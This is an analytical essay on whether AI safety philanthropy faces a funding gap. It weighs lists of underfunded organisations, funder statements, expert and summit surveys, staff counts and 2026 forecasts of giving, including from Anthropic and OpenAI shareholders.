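Suppose a funder turns down an engineer who asked for $100,000 to test a new alignment idea. The funder knows whether it refused for lack of money. Established researchers might say in a survey that the idea deserves more attention, but few of them will have seen the proposal. An employer could say whether it would hire the engineer, but its answer might depend on whether it had a manager free and would not show whether the project deserved a grant.

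Funders could therefore give the most direct evidence, but Alexander asked his respondents how much different goods were worth, not what they had refused for lack of money. MATS came closer when it interviewed funders of independent researchers, who said there were plenty of talented applicants but wanted more proposals in a few established research directions and fewer speculative new ones. By these funders' standard, some of the unfunded work was not part of a funding gap. AE Studio's respondents, who thought the field covered too few approaches, might have set a different standard.

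## Lists of underfunded organisations and research areas, late 2024 and 2025

Two of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators, called recommenders, later published lists of organisations they thought could use more money. Evaluators know which applications they liked but could not fully fund. In December 2024, Benjamin Todd argued in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* that the field had grown quickly since the release of ChatGPT but its funding had not kept pace. He thought recent decisions by the field's largest donor had made some of the opportunities even better.

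### Work that Good Ventures left to others

Todd estimated that Good Ventures supplied more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety. He sorted the work it had stopped funding or did not fully fund into his own categories.

| Kind of work | Example | Position, according to Todd |
|---|---|---|
| Republican-leaning think tanks | Foundation for American Innovation | Many had lost funding |
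| Problems beyond alignment | Whether digital minds can feel | Funding stopped |
| The rationality community, which studies how to reason well | LessWrong, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Funding stopped |
| High-school outreach | Non-trivial | Funding stopped |
| Think tanks outside the US | More than 20 groups | Many don't want to seem influenced by an American funder |
| Technical safety nonprofits | FAR AI | Probably underfunded, partly because Open Philanthropy struggled to hire grantmakers |
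| Political campaigns | None named | Foundations can't contribute |
| Work below the funding bar | Most agent foundations research, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems | Rejected on merit |
| Nuclear security | None named | Less cost-effective on average, so not an official cause |

Whether a category has a funding gap depends partly on why it lacks money. A good political campaign can lack money however low Good Ventures sets its bar, because foundations can't legally fund campaigns. So can a good European think tank that turns down American money. Agent foundations research mostly went unfunded because Open Philanthropy's staff, who advise Good Ventures, thought it wasn't good enough. By their standard there was no gap, though Todd pointed out that they could be wrong.

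Todd guessed that organisations in these categories had access to only about 25% of the available philanthropic money, and that in the fund's latest round they faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher. In the hypothetical case of five projects, suppose Good Ventures funds everything rated 5 or above, except the project rated 6, which belongs to a category it avoids. That project would have to clear a bar of 8 elsewhere, 1.6 times as high, so it would get nothing. Measuring the resulting gap would require adding up the cost of all such projects, which he did not attempt.

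He also thought that Open Philanthropy could easily miss new organisations that needed less than $250,000 and grants that had to be made quickly. Smaller donors could support these first and pass the successful ones on.

### Todd's lower bound

The Survival and Flourishing Fund had planned to give $5–15 million in that round but gave more than $19 million. Todd thought this still left gaps. He named 14 organisations, counting the Center for AI Safety and its political arm as one, to illustrate a rough lower bound on what a donor could do with another $10 million.

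He meant a lower bound on how much good the money would do, since he expected that a donor who searched harder could find something better. He did not mean that the field was at least $10 million short. The logic is sound, because if a donor can spend $10 million on these organisations, the best use of the money must be at least as good. But the argument depends on whether the organisations could absorb the money and what they would achieve with it.

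Todd gave amounts for only two of them. Non-trivial had a $1 million funding gap. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, received $250,000 from the fund, but Todd would have been happy for it to receive $1 million. The two gaps total $1.75 million. For the rest, he wrote that the Center for AI Safety could use more than the $2.7 million it and its political arm had received, that the computing budget of METR, which tests models, was growing rapidly, and that Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, faced a major shortfall. Organisations of this size could plausibly spend another $8.25 million, but the list doesn't establish that.

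The evidence that the work is valuable is weaker. Todd did not estimate what any of the organisations would achieve, and said he was not recommending all of them. He expected diminishing returns from adding fellows to MATS and two newer fellowship programmes, and said Lightcone's value depended partly on what a donor thought of the rationality community. The list therefore shows that one well-informed evaluator could think of reasonable ways to spend $10 million, which is a lower bound on the funding gap only for donors who share his judgement.

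The fund had also published a list of organisations that would have received more if it had given out another $5 million or $10 million. This list comes closer to measuring a shortfall, because evaluators had read the applications and the total was fixed. But Todd warned that the evaluators had put less effort into this part of the ranking. The list also can't show where good applications would have run out, because the $5 million and $10 million amounts were set in advance.

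Lists like these can also go out of date because people act on them. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Todd's post, one reader reported selling $200,000 more in OpenAI shares than planned in order to donate. Todd expected new donors to cover the most pressing gaps within a couple of years.

### Mowshowitz's list of nonprofits

*The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025) contains a much longer list. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger, had served as a recommender for the fund in 2021, 2024 and 2025. He struggled to find worthy applications in 2021, found plenty in 2024, and found even more in 2025, many from organisations growing beyond what the fund could support. This is one person's impression, but it is useful because he compared all three rounds, presumably with similar tastes.

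Most of the organisations came from the 2024 and 2025 rounds, and he added some that had not applied. He left out those that asked not to appear, those he knew too little about, and those he thought would make poor use of extra money. He did not say which reason applied to which organisation, so readers can infer very little from an organisation's absence.

He gave each organisation a confidence level. High meant he knew enough to be confident that the organisation was at least a good choice, while medium and low meant donors should do more research of their own. Even a low rating was a positive judgement, since he thought most organisations would not come close to making the list. A rating could also be lower only because his information was old. He spent more time than the fund required but still could not seriously investigate every promising application. Some of his judgements relied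 on private information or on endorsements from people he trusted.

He also sorted the organisations by "funding needed":

- Low: less than about $250,000 could probably meet the whole need.
- Medium: the full need was plausibly between $250,000 and $2 million.
- High: the organisation could probably make good use of more than $2 million.

These were his own estimates, and he didn't publish the budgets or calculations behind them. He put organisations in the "high" group only if he was confident that they could use more money after receiving the fund's grants. One reader objected to the labels, because a tiny organisation that would close without $100,000 is in the "low" group, while a comfortable one with large expansion plans can be in the "high" group.

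### Adding up the needs

The list's six sections on AI research, education and policy contain 46 entries. The lowest total funding need consistent with Zvi's categories is about $50 million, counting $2 million for each entry rated high, $250,000 for each rated medium and nothing for the rest.

| His confidence | High need | Medium need | Low or no need | Minimum total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 11 | 11 | 5 | $24.75 million |
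| Medium | 5 | 1 | 2 | $10.25 million |
| Low | 7 | 3 | 1 | $14.75 million |
| All | 23 | 15 | 8 | $49.75 million |

The high category has no upper limit, so the total has none either. Lightcone counts for $2 million in the table, but he thought it could use more than ten times its annual cost of about $3 million and still produce excellent returns. Replacing its $2 million with $30 million would raise the total to almost $78 million.

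Some needs also overlap. One entry is for two people doing research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has its own entry. Including the section on funds that pass donations on would increase the overlap, because money given to the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both in the high group, would go to organisations like those elsewhere on the list.

The organisations may not all be able to expand at once. Zvi observed that nearly everyone seemed eager to double their staff, but also saw a shortage of leaders and managers. An organisation that could spend another $2 million if it expanded alone might struggle to do so if 22 others were trying to hire the same managers.

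The total also depends heavily on one reviewer's taste. Counting only the entries he was highly confident in halves the minimum. His favourite was Lightcone, and he disclosed that he sat on the board of the organisation it used to belong to. A donor who shared his general aims but not his enthusiasm for agent foundations research could remove several more entries. The $50 million is therefore a rough minimum for what he thought these organisations could use. To estimate a funding gap, he would have had to apply one stated standard to all of them and subtract the money they were likely to receive anyway.

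Zvi's list supports part of Todd's argument. Eight of the organisations Todd named were in the high group a year later, which suggests they could have used more than $16 million in total. The two lists are not independent, since both men had evaluated applications for the same fund. They also differ on Non-trivial. Todd listed a $1 million gap, which would put it in the medium group, but Zvi put it in the low group. New donations during the year could explain the difference, or the two men may have judged the organisation's needs differently.

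Zvi advised donors not to think only about what the next dollar would pay for. That would reward organisations for putting their best work at risk instead of paying for it first. Two organisations with the same budget and shortfall could then look very different, depending on which projects they said they would have to cut.

### What the second funder covered in 2025

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $34 million for 89 organisations in 2025, up from $19.86 million in 2024. About $29.4 million of the 2025 total, or 86%, went to organisations working on AI. This is the midpoint between $28.2 million, which counts only organisations that clearly focus on AI, and $30.6 million, which also counts all the money for organisations that do some AI work alongside other causes.

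The fund gave about $2.6 million to work on biological risks but only about $160,000 to work on other global catastrophic risks, such as nuclear war, so it did little to fill the gap in nuclear security that Todd had described. It gave over 70% more in total than in 2024, but one of its recommenders thought that applications had outgrown its budget.

### The largest funder's request for others

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* appeared in October 2025, when the organisation was still called Open Philanthropy. It agrees with Todd that Good Ventures chose not to fund some outstanding opportunities, such as certain conservative policy groups. It also agrees that policy organisations needed donors who suited their political and national setting, such as European donors for groups working on European policy.

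The organisation also admitted to blind spots. It had been slow to recognise that more capable AI models made technical safety research more valuable, and was now catching up. It was glad that the independent AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had supported some of this research in the meantime. Its remaining reason was that the field as a whole received too little money for the size of the risks.

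For these reasons, Coefficient Giving said that it could typically offer outside donors opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. It did not explain how it had calculated this range. Todd's similar range of 1.5 to 3 estimated how much higher a bar some organisations had to clear, whereas Coefficient Giving's compares selected opportunities with the weakest grants Good Ventures was still willing to make. Neither range measures the size of a funding gap, and Coefficient Giving's claim could be true whether such opportunities totalled $5 million or $500 million.

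Many grantees also wanted only a minority of their money to come from any one donor, so $1 from someone else could allow Good Ventures to give about $1 more. This doesn't automatically double the value of the outside dollar, because Good Ventures would otherwise have spent its own dollar elsewhere. If a project does v units of good per dollar and Good Ventures' marginal grants do 1, the outside donor's net effect is

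2v − 1

When v is 1, the donor achieves 1 unit with or without the match. When v is 2, the donor achieves 3 units with the match and 2 without it. The match therefore helps only if the project is better than what Good Ventures would otherwise have funded.

Coefficient Giving argued that the field received too little by comparing it with climate change. Philanthropists gave about $9–15 billion to address climate change in 2023, which Coefficient Giving estimated was about 20 times what AI safety and security received in 2024. That ratio implies $450–750 million for AI safety and security, four to nearly seven times McAleese's 2024 total of $111.2 million.

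Part of the difference probably comes from what each estimate includes. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving put its 2024 commitments at $168 million, covering technical safety, security and field-building. McAleese had counted only $63.6 million from the organisation. Even the higher figure leaves more than $280 million a year to come from other philanthropists.

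Comparing AI safety philanthropy with climate philanthropy can't establish a shortfall, whatever the right ratio is, because climate philanthropy might itself be too small or too large, and a dollar might achieve more in one field than in the other. The comparison also leaves out government and company spending. It does support the claim that few philanthropists had taken up AI safety. That makes untouched opportunities more likely but doesn't show how much they would cost. The largest funder's spending was also changing fast. It gave about $400 million in 2025, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*.

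Coefficient Giving was advising more than 20 individual donors and wanted to hear from others who could give at least $250,000 a year. It would not receive the donations, so it had less to gain than a charity raising money for itself. But one of its stated aims was to make the organisations it supported less dependent on Good Ventures, and new donors would support many of those organisations.

Coefficient Giving later wrote in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that most activities that would help with advanced AI had no significant project behind them, mainly because funders received no promising applications for them. Its examples included policy advice in neglected countries and better written specifications of how AI models should behave. An activity like this can be badly neglected without having a funding gap, since there is no project to fund yet.

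### Experts rank research areas

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025), a project of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked researchers which areas deserved funding. The team divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas, leaving out governance, and invited 515 researchers, mainly people who had written important papers in each area. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 responded, or about 10%. Respondents chose the areas they knew and gave 546 assessments, an average of about five per area.

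Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area from 1 to 5. The first, measuring importance, was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing over $10 billion in economic damage. The second, measuring tractability, was that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the average ratings to get a "promise" score of up to 25.

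| Research area | Importance (answers) | Tractability (answers) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
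| Finding hidden abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |

Forecasting's first place depends on very few ratings. Only three people rated its importance, and if one of them had given it a 4 instead of a 5, its score would have been 19.83 and it would have ranked third. The survey excluded 29 areas with fewer than three ratings on either question, and described its results as directional. It also said that its list of the 15 most promising areas included only those averaging at least 4 on both questions, but two of the 15 averaged 3.86 and 3.5 for tractability.

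The broader pattern is somewhat more reliable. Tests for dangerous abilities and work on interactions between several AI systems did well, while traditional machine-learning theory did badly. Respondents may have favoured their own specialities, but this could not be checked because the survey was anonymous.

Respondents all considered the same sum and timescale, but they could still agree that every area deserved the money. All but one of the 53 rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions. Giving $10 million to each of the top 15 areas would cost $150 million over two years, but the $10 million was the survey's own figure. Nobody had estimated what each area needed or subtracted funding that was already planned. Open Philanthropy, for instance, was planning to spend $40 million across 21 research areas, including work on whether models can hide dangerous behaviour.

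A low tractability rating is also hard to interpret. Respondents rated access control, which limits who can use or tamper with a model, as very important but not very tractable. They might have thought that money would not help, or that $10 million was far too little. In the second case, the area could have one of the largest funding gaps and still rank low. The paper concluded that areas like this probably needed larger, multi-year programmes.

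O'Brien and colleagues concluded that tests for dangerous abilities were underfunded relative to their importance. Their most direct evidence was that 5 of the 31 respondents who favoured this work wrote that a lack of funding for top talent was the main obstacle. These respondents raised the problem without being asked specifically about funding, so others may have agreed. Funders can still use this evidence to decide where to look for a shortage, but not to estimate its size.

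### Counting staff by research agenda

A research area can also look neglected because few people work on it. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), funded by Coefficient Giving, describes the field agenda by agenda, where an agenda is a group of papers and people with similar methods or aims. It defines AI safety as technical work to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended harmful effects, which leaves out policy and deliberate misuse.

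For some agendas, the authors estimated the number of full-time staff:

- More than 500 people, "in some sense", work on iterative alignment, which means improving a model's behaviour by adjusting its outputs. This includes the teams at most AI companies that refine models after their initial training.
- Between 10 and 50 work on unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model.
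- Between 2 and 20 work on using weaker models to supervise stronger ones, according to the review's page *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025).

The authors spent only about two hours on each entry and said they were specialists in almost none of the subjects. According to the review's *Methodology* page, they collected more than 3,000 links from a year of papers, forum posts and other sources. They used language models to filter and sort these, then checked the remaining links by hand because the models had missed things. They divided the work into about 70 agendas and asked 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best.

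The LessWrong version, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (2025), contained some errors. Someone from AE Studio commented that the entry on its work listed three papers with apparently invented titles and a critique that did not exist. These errors are a reason to check an individual entry before relying on it, though they don't mean that the staff estimates are wrong.

The review has no funding totals, and the staff estimates can't replace them. At the $100,000 to $300,000 a year that Hobbhahn suggested for each member of a new group, 2 to 20 people would cost between $200,000 and $6 million a year. This range is wide and covers only current spending. Adding up the estimates could also count people twice, because the same person may work on several agendas.

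A staff count, like a spending total, leaves out proposals that funders liked but could not afford, so an agenda with ten researchers could have a large funding gap or none.

Counts by organisation have a similar limit and can miss groups altogether. One commenter on *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) thought it left out dozens of organisations that did at least some safety work. Its growth chart also flattened in 2025, possibly because the count stopped in September, before it could include every organisation founded that year.

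## The February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only meeting for people who work on existential risk. Before the 2026 summit, the organisers asked attendees how large the risk is, when AGI will arrive and which work should receive more resources. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the answers of the 59 attendees who agreed to publication. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote most of the text. The organisers said they had checked every claim by hand and found no errors.

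The report's most relevant statement about a funding gap is "Talent, not funding, is currently the binding constraint on the AI safety field." The organisers took this from attendees' memos, and the published report shows no survey question about it. The survey asked about resources without separating money from people.

### What the respondents wanted more of

The main question was whether, "on the current margin", the community working on existential risks should direct more or fewer resources to each of several risks and fields. Respondents answered on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). The last column below is each average multiplied by 59, which assumes that all 59 respondents rated every item.

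| Risk or field | Average score | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled human takeover | +0.78 | +46 |
| Better futures | +0.51 | +30 |
| Misaligned AI takeover | −0.14 | −8 |

In an AI-enabled human takeover, people use AI to seize lasting power, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. In a misaligned AI takeover, AI systems take control in pursuit of goals that nobody intended. "Better futures" work is meant to make the long-term future good, beyond ensuring that humanity survives.

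Support for work on human takeover was strong, with 43 of the 59 respondents choosing "more" or "much more". The negative score for misaligned AI depended on far fewer answers. It would have been zero if four people had answered "more" instead of "less", whereas 23 people would have had to answer "less" instead of "more" to bring the score for human takeover down to zero.

Views on resources for misaligned AI also varied with when respondents expected AGI, which the survey defined as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of this by 2033. Respondents whose date was 2032 or earlier leaned towards more resources for misaligned AI, while those with later dates leaned substantially towards fewer.

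This makes the choice of respondents important. One commenter compared the results with a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The middle half of the median dates for full automation in that survey ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120, while the middle half of the summit's dates for AGI ran from 2031 to 2036. The definitions differ, but not by enough to explain the gap. If the pattern among the summit's respondents held more widely, a sample with later dates would have given misaligned AI an even lower score.

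The organisers also asked respondents to choose up to three sub-fields that were most important to direct "significantly more resources to". Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and US-China relations ranked highest. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth of 14.

Fifty-eight people answered, so 15% is about nine people, and each person accounts for almost two percentage points. If everyone had made all three choices and the choices had been spread evenly, each sub-field would have received 21%. With an average of two choices per person, the even share would have been 14%, about what technical research received. So although technical research ranked in the lower half, the result does not show that respondents had turned against it. Someone who considers it the most important work in the field could still leave it out because it already has more staff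 and more established funders than corporate advocacy.

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a later post about AI governance, cites the high ranking of advocacy and policy to argue that extra effort does more good in advocacy than in research. The ranking is reasonable evidence that the summit's respondents would agree, but it doesn't show that advocacy groups had good projects that lacked donors.

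### Where the claim about talent comes from

The sentence about talent appears under "Areas of broad consensus", in a part of the report that summarises common themes from attendees' memos. The summary at the top of the page states that attendees "broadly agree" on talent as the binding constraint but doesn't mention the memos, so a reader who stops there will probably take this for a survey result. One commenter who found the report "very enlightening" listed the sentence first among its most interesting points.

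The organisers reported how many people answered the survey, but for the claim about talent they did not publish how many attendees wrote memos, how many of the memos discussed what limits the field, or how many disagreed. If 40 people wrote memos, ten of them discussed the question and nine of the ten named talent, a summary could fairly describe this as broad agreement, even though it would come from only nine people. The organisers could have included the question in their questionnaire, which went to at least 59 attendees.

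The memos may also understate how many attendees' organisations were short of money, because people choose what to write about. A memo arguing that the field needs more founders or managers gives every reader something to act on, while an attendee whose organisation is running out of money may prefer to speak privately to a funder at the meeting.

The use of an AI model to draft the report adds some uncertainty. Percentages are easy to check against the survey data, but two careful people could read the same memos and disagree about whether they show a consensus. The organiser who replied to comments stood by the list of consensus areas as an accurate, if rough, reflection of the survey data and the memos.

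The claim may still be right. People who write a memo have usually thought about its subject for longer than people who tick a box. Some of the memo writers may have been grantmakers, who know which applications they turned down and why. *Summit on Existential Security 2023* (Labenz and Thomson, 2023) described that year's meeting as one for professionals who work on existential risk directly or indirectly, for example through grantmaking. The 2026 claim would deserve considerable weight if it came mainly from grantmakers who had money but could not find projects to fund, but readers can't tell whether it did because the claim is reported without names or reasons.

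Other publications from 2026 reach similar conclusions. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reviews the posts and documents its author could find in late April and concludes that senior people are scarce. It also warns that the only available sources are often outdated or unreliable. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, from May, identifies grantmakers and founders as the people most lacking. The two are not fully independent, because Julian Hazell commented on a draft of the review and had written an earlier version of the post about grantmakers. The summit's memos may also have come from the same circle.

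It also matters what "binding" means. In economics, a constraint is binding if relaxing it would allow more output. If talent is the only binding constraint, extra money achieves nothing until more people arrive. People often use the term more loosely, to mean that talent is the larger of two problems. The leaders 80,000 Hours surveyed in 2017 rated talent above money but still expected extra funding to help. The published summary doesn't make clear which meaning the memo writers intended, and under the looser one there could still be a funding gap.

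### Who attended and what they had read

A commenter named Jan argued that the organisers had selected attendees for a common outlook, which he associated with effective altruism and two shared workplaces, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. He estimated that the invitees represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. He described an echo chamber in which organisers invite people who broadly agree, give them memos by the group's most central members, poll them, and present the answers as the view of the field's leaders.

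The organiser accepted the point about selection as fair for an event about existential risk. Another commenter replied that this missed Jan's point, because many people worry about existential risk without sharing that outlook. The commenter gave five examples: the circles around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the campaign group Pause AI, academic machine learning, Anthropic, and people who study the interactions of many AI systems with each other and with society. An attendee answered that about two and a half of these groups were "decently" represented, but did not claim that this was enough.

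The organiser's reply therefore does not answer the objection, which affects the claim about talent as well as the survey. Todd had listed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the wider rationality community among those that Good Ventures no longer funded. At a meeting with few people from such groups, attendees would say less about a lack of money. Those who lead established organisations have already found donors, so their most pressing problem is likely to be hiring.

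"Leaders" also describes the attendees only loosely. In 2023, the organisers expected about 160 attendees. Eight advisers chose some of them based on their work and how helpful they might be to others, and the organisers asked about 25 people to recommend lesser-known contacts. Labenz and Thomson stressed they weren't trying to gather the people doing the highest-value work. If the 2026 summit had a similar guest list, its 59 published respondents would be a little over a third of those present, and some would be there because they were new to the community. One commenter thought that people at any gathering this large varied too much in seniority for their average view to represent that of leaders.

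The organisers acknowledged that publishing only the answers of people who consented adds a further bias. Its direction is hard to guess. The Centre for Effective Altruism advised readers of *Key EA decision-makers on the future of EA*, a 2023 survey of another invitation-only meeting, to treat the results as the average view of the people who accepted an invitation. That advice also suits the 2026 results.

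Jan also thought that attendees' reading had influenced their answers, since well-known people had argued in widely read memos for more work on AI-enabled human takeover and the organisers had put those memos on the reading list. The organiser agreed that some talks and popular memos had emphasised this risk, and that some people had taken the survey after reading them. In defence of the results, the organiser replied that:

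- attendees' votes had soon replaced the organisers' own choices in deciding which memos to display most prominently
- attendees had voted heavily for memos about risks from aligned AI, such as the concentration of power, while some of the organisers' early choices had received fewer votes
- many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda.

The votes are a weak answer to Jan because they show that the memos were popular, and a popular memo reaches more people before they fill in a survey. The timing would be a good answer, but the organiser lacked full data and was giving an impression. If the survey form recorded when each person replied, the organisers could compare early answers with late ones.

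Even without that comparison, reading the memos is unlikely to explain the whole result. Suppose half the respondents had read them first, and the group would otherwise have averaged zero. The memos would have had to raise readers' answers by more than one and a half points on average to produce the overall score of +0.78, on a scale that ends at +2. A half-point shift among those readers is more plausible, and without it the overall score would still have been about +0.53. Jan's objection is a good reason to distrust the exact score, but most respondents probably did favour more work on human takeover.

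### How people can want more resources when money is not the limit

Jan's last objection was to the wording of the resource question. Some respondents may have imagined dividing a fixed total, so that more for one risk meant less for another. Others may have imagined the total growing, in which case they could vote for more resources for every risk. The organiser's reply did not address this.

The difference can produce a negative score from people who all agree. Imagine that every respondent would give misaligned AI a smaller share of a fixed total but more money if the total grew. Anyone who assumed a fixed total would answer −1, and anyone who assumed a growing one would answer +1. If f is the proportion who assumed a fixed total, the average is

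(1 − f) × 1 + f × (−1) = 1 − 2f

An average of −0.14 would then mean that 57% assumed a fixed total, which is quite plausible. But this can't be the full explanation, because people who expect AGI after 2032 have no obvious reason to read the question differently from those who expect it sooner. The split between the two groups suggests a real disagreement about misaligned AI. It is unclear whether the people who answered "less" wanted to cut the work or only wanted other work to grow faster.

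Some respondents' written comments show that an answer could reflect something quite different from an opinion about funding. One thought that all of these issues deserved much more support and had used the ratings to indicate which were most neglected. Another wanted the community to spend less on AI-enabled bioterrorism because they thought national security agencies would probably deal with it. A third pointed out that the best use of resources depends on who gives the money and how they distribute it.

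A respondent can also want more resources for a field without wanting more money. Suppose AI safety has 100 suitable people and enough money to employ 120. Seventy of them work on misaligned AI, ten on human takeover and 20 on everything else. A respondent who thinks 20 people should work on human takeover would answer "more" for that field, but moving ten people there from misaligned AI would be enough. Total spending would stay the same, and another $5 million would make no difference until someone found more people to hire.

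In practice, the money may also be poorly distributed across sub-fields. The 20 unfilled jobs might all be in technical research, while a policy group with two good candidates can't hire them because the main funder avoids its kind of work. Talent would then limit the field as a whole, even though the policy group lacked money. An advocate for that group could agree with the memo about the field and still name policy among the sub-fields that should receive significantly more resources.

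The shortage of grantmakers blurs the distinction further, because a funder with too few people to assess applications can leave good projects without money, as Open Philanthropy's staffing suggested in 2023. In a comment on the May post, Scott Alexander recalled asking why organisations did not recruit grantmakers from the many bright young people who wanted to work for them. Hazell told him that the job needed relatively senior AI safety specialists, with perhaps six or more years of work experience.

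## Forecasts in 2026 that money will outgrow the field

The money available to give away grew quickly in 2026, which makes a shortage of grantmakers matter more. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest on the crowdfunding platform Manifund, lists what each funder gave to AI safety in 2025 and roughly what it is expected to give in 2026. Its compiler works mainly from public information, calls many of the numbers best guesses, and revises them as news arrives. The figures all cover past or planned spending, not the size of any shortfall.

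| Funder ($ million) | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026, summer edition | Expected in 2026, November edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | 200 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 250 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | not listed | not listed | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 | 45 |
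| Total, with smaller funders | about 550 | about 1,800 | about 1,850 |

Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit, and Astralis pools money from donors in several countries. Lightcone Commons, announced in July 2026, gives several funders a shared panel of evaluators. On these figures, giving more than triples in a year, while Coefficient Giving's share falls from nearly three-quarters to a little over half.

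The total counts some money twice. Coefficient supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes small grants. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has made $2.8 million of its 2026 grants through Manifund, and the Long-Term Future Fund is putting about $2 million into Lightcone Commons. Even if Coefficient paid for all $11 million of BlueDot's expected grants, these overlaps would come to about $16 million, or less than 1% of the total. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor, is also providing $29 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round and about $5 million for Lightcone Commons. If Coefficient's $1 billion already includes those gifts, the overlap rises to about $50 million, which is still under 3% of the total.

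The individual estimates are a bigger source of error. For the summer edition, the compiler took the increase in a running total on Longview's website, from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million by June, and doubled it to cover the full year. The November edition instead used $200 million, a target from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. This change of method lowered the forecast by $150 million, although Longview still expected 2026 to be "substantially bigger" than 2025.

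In June the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, was finalising more than $130 million of grants for "AI resilience". The $250 million is the compiler's guess for the full year. AI resilience includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of AI models. By 1 November the foundation had not published a list of these grants.

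### What Coefficient's $1 billion rests on

According to the bulletin's notes, the $1 billion figure comes from a post by Coefficient's Luke Muehlhauser and covers catastrophic risks in general, which would include pandemics. In September, Coefficient Giving made the stronger claim that it was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026 to technical AI safety, security and field-building, up from $351 million in 2025. It said it had committed another $150 million or more to biosecurity.

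That is hard to reconcile with Coefficient's total. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, chief executive Alexander Berger expected Coefficient to give away about $2 billion in 2026. Roughly half of that was a $1 billion allocation to global health charities that GiveWell recommends. The other half would have to cover AI safety, biosecurity, farm animal welfare and everything else, which leaves at most $850 million for AI. Berger may have been rounding or thinking of payments instead of commitments.

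The public record can't settle this. By 1 November, Coefficient's grant databases and three large grants it announced separately accounted for about $527 million of its 2026 giving to AI safety and related risks. That is a little over half of $1 billion, but Coefficient often adds grants to its databases late.

Some 2026 commitments are also multi-year grants, including more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. These two grants add $138 million to the year's commitments but pay for about $58 million of work a year.

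### Shares in OpenAI and Anthropic

Much larger sums could come from people and institutions that own shares in AI companies. Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, made a widely quoted estimate in *The third wave of American philanthropy* (May 2026). Africa Jobs Fund's *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy in Africa* reproduces her calculation.

| Source | Calculation | Assets |
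|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of a company worth $850 billion | about $220 billion |
| Anthropic's seven founders | 80% of a 13% stake in a company worth $900 billion | about $90 billion |
| Anthropic's employees | Earlier estimate of $20–40 billion, raised because the company had grown | about $60 billion |
| Total | | about $370 billion |

The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and Anthropic adds its own shares to those that employees donate. If these donors paid out 10% of the total each year, they would give about $37 billion to all causes. Ransohoff thought the figure could approach $100 billion if the companies doubled in value and donors gave faster.

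Anthropic's IPO on 19 November 2026 put a market price on part of this wealth. The company sold shares at $83, and they closed at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The founders hold about 10% of the company, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Their stake is smaller than Ransohoff assumed, but the company is worth more than he assumed. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values the founders' pledge at $112 billion at the offer price.

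Her figure for employees also looks low. About half of them take part in the matching scheme, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock to a new ‘public benefit’ fund*. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion and that Anthropic's match could add $53 billion.

The same estimate includes $80 billion for a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which was not part of Ransohoff's sum. Adding it to the founders' pledge, the employees' pledges, the match and her $220 billion for the OpenAI Foundation gives almost $490 billion. But the fund may spend little on AI safety. It belongs to Anthropic, and its first commitment was $200 million to study AI's effects on workers.

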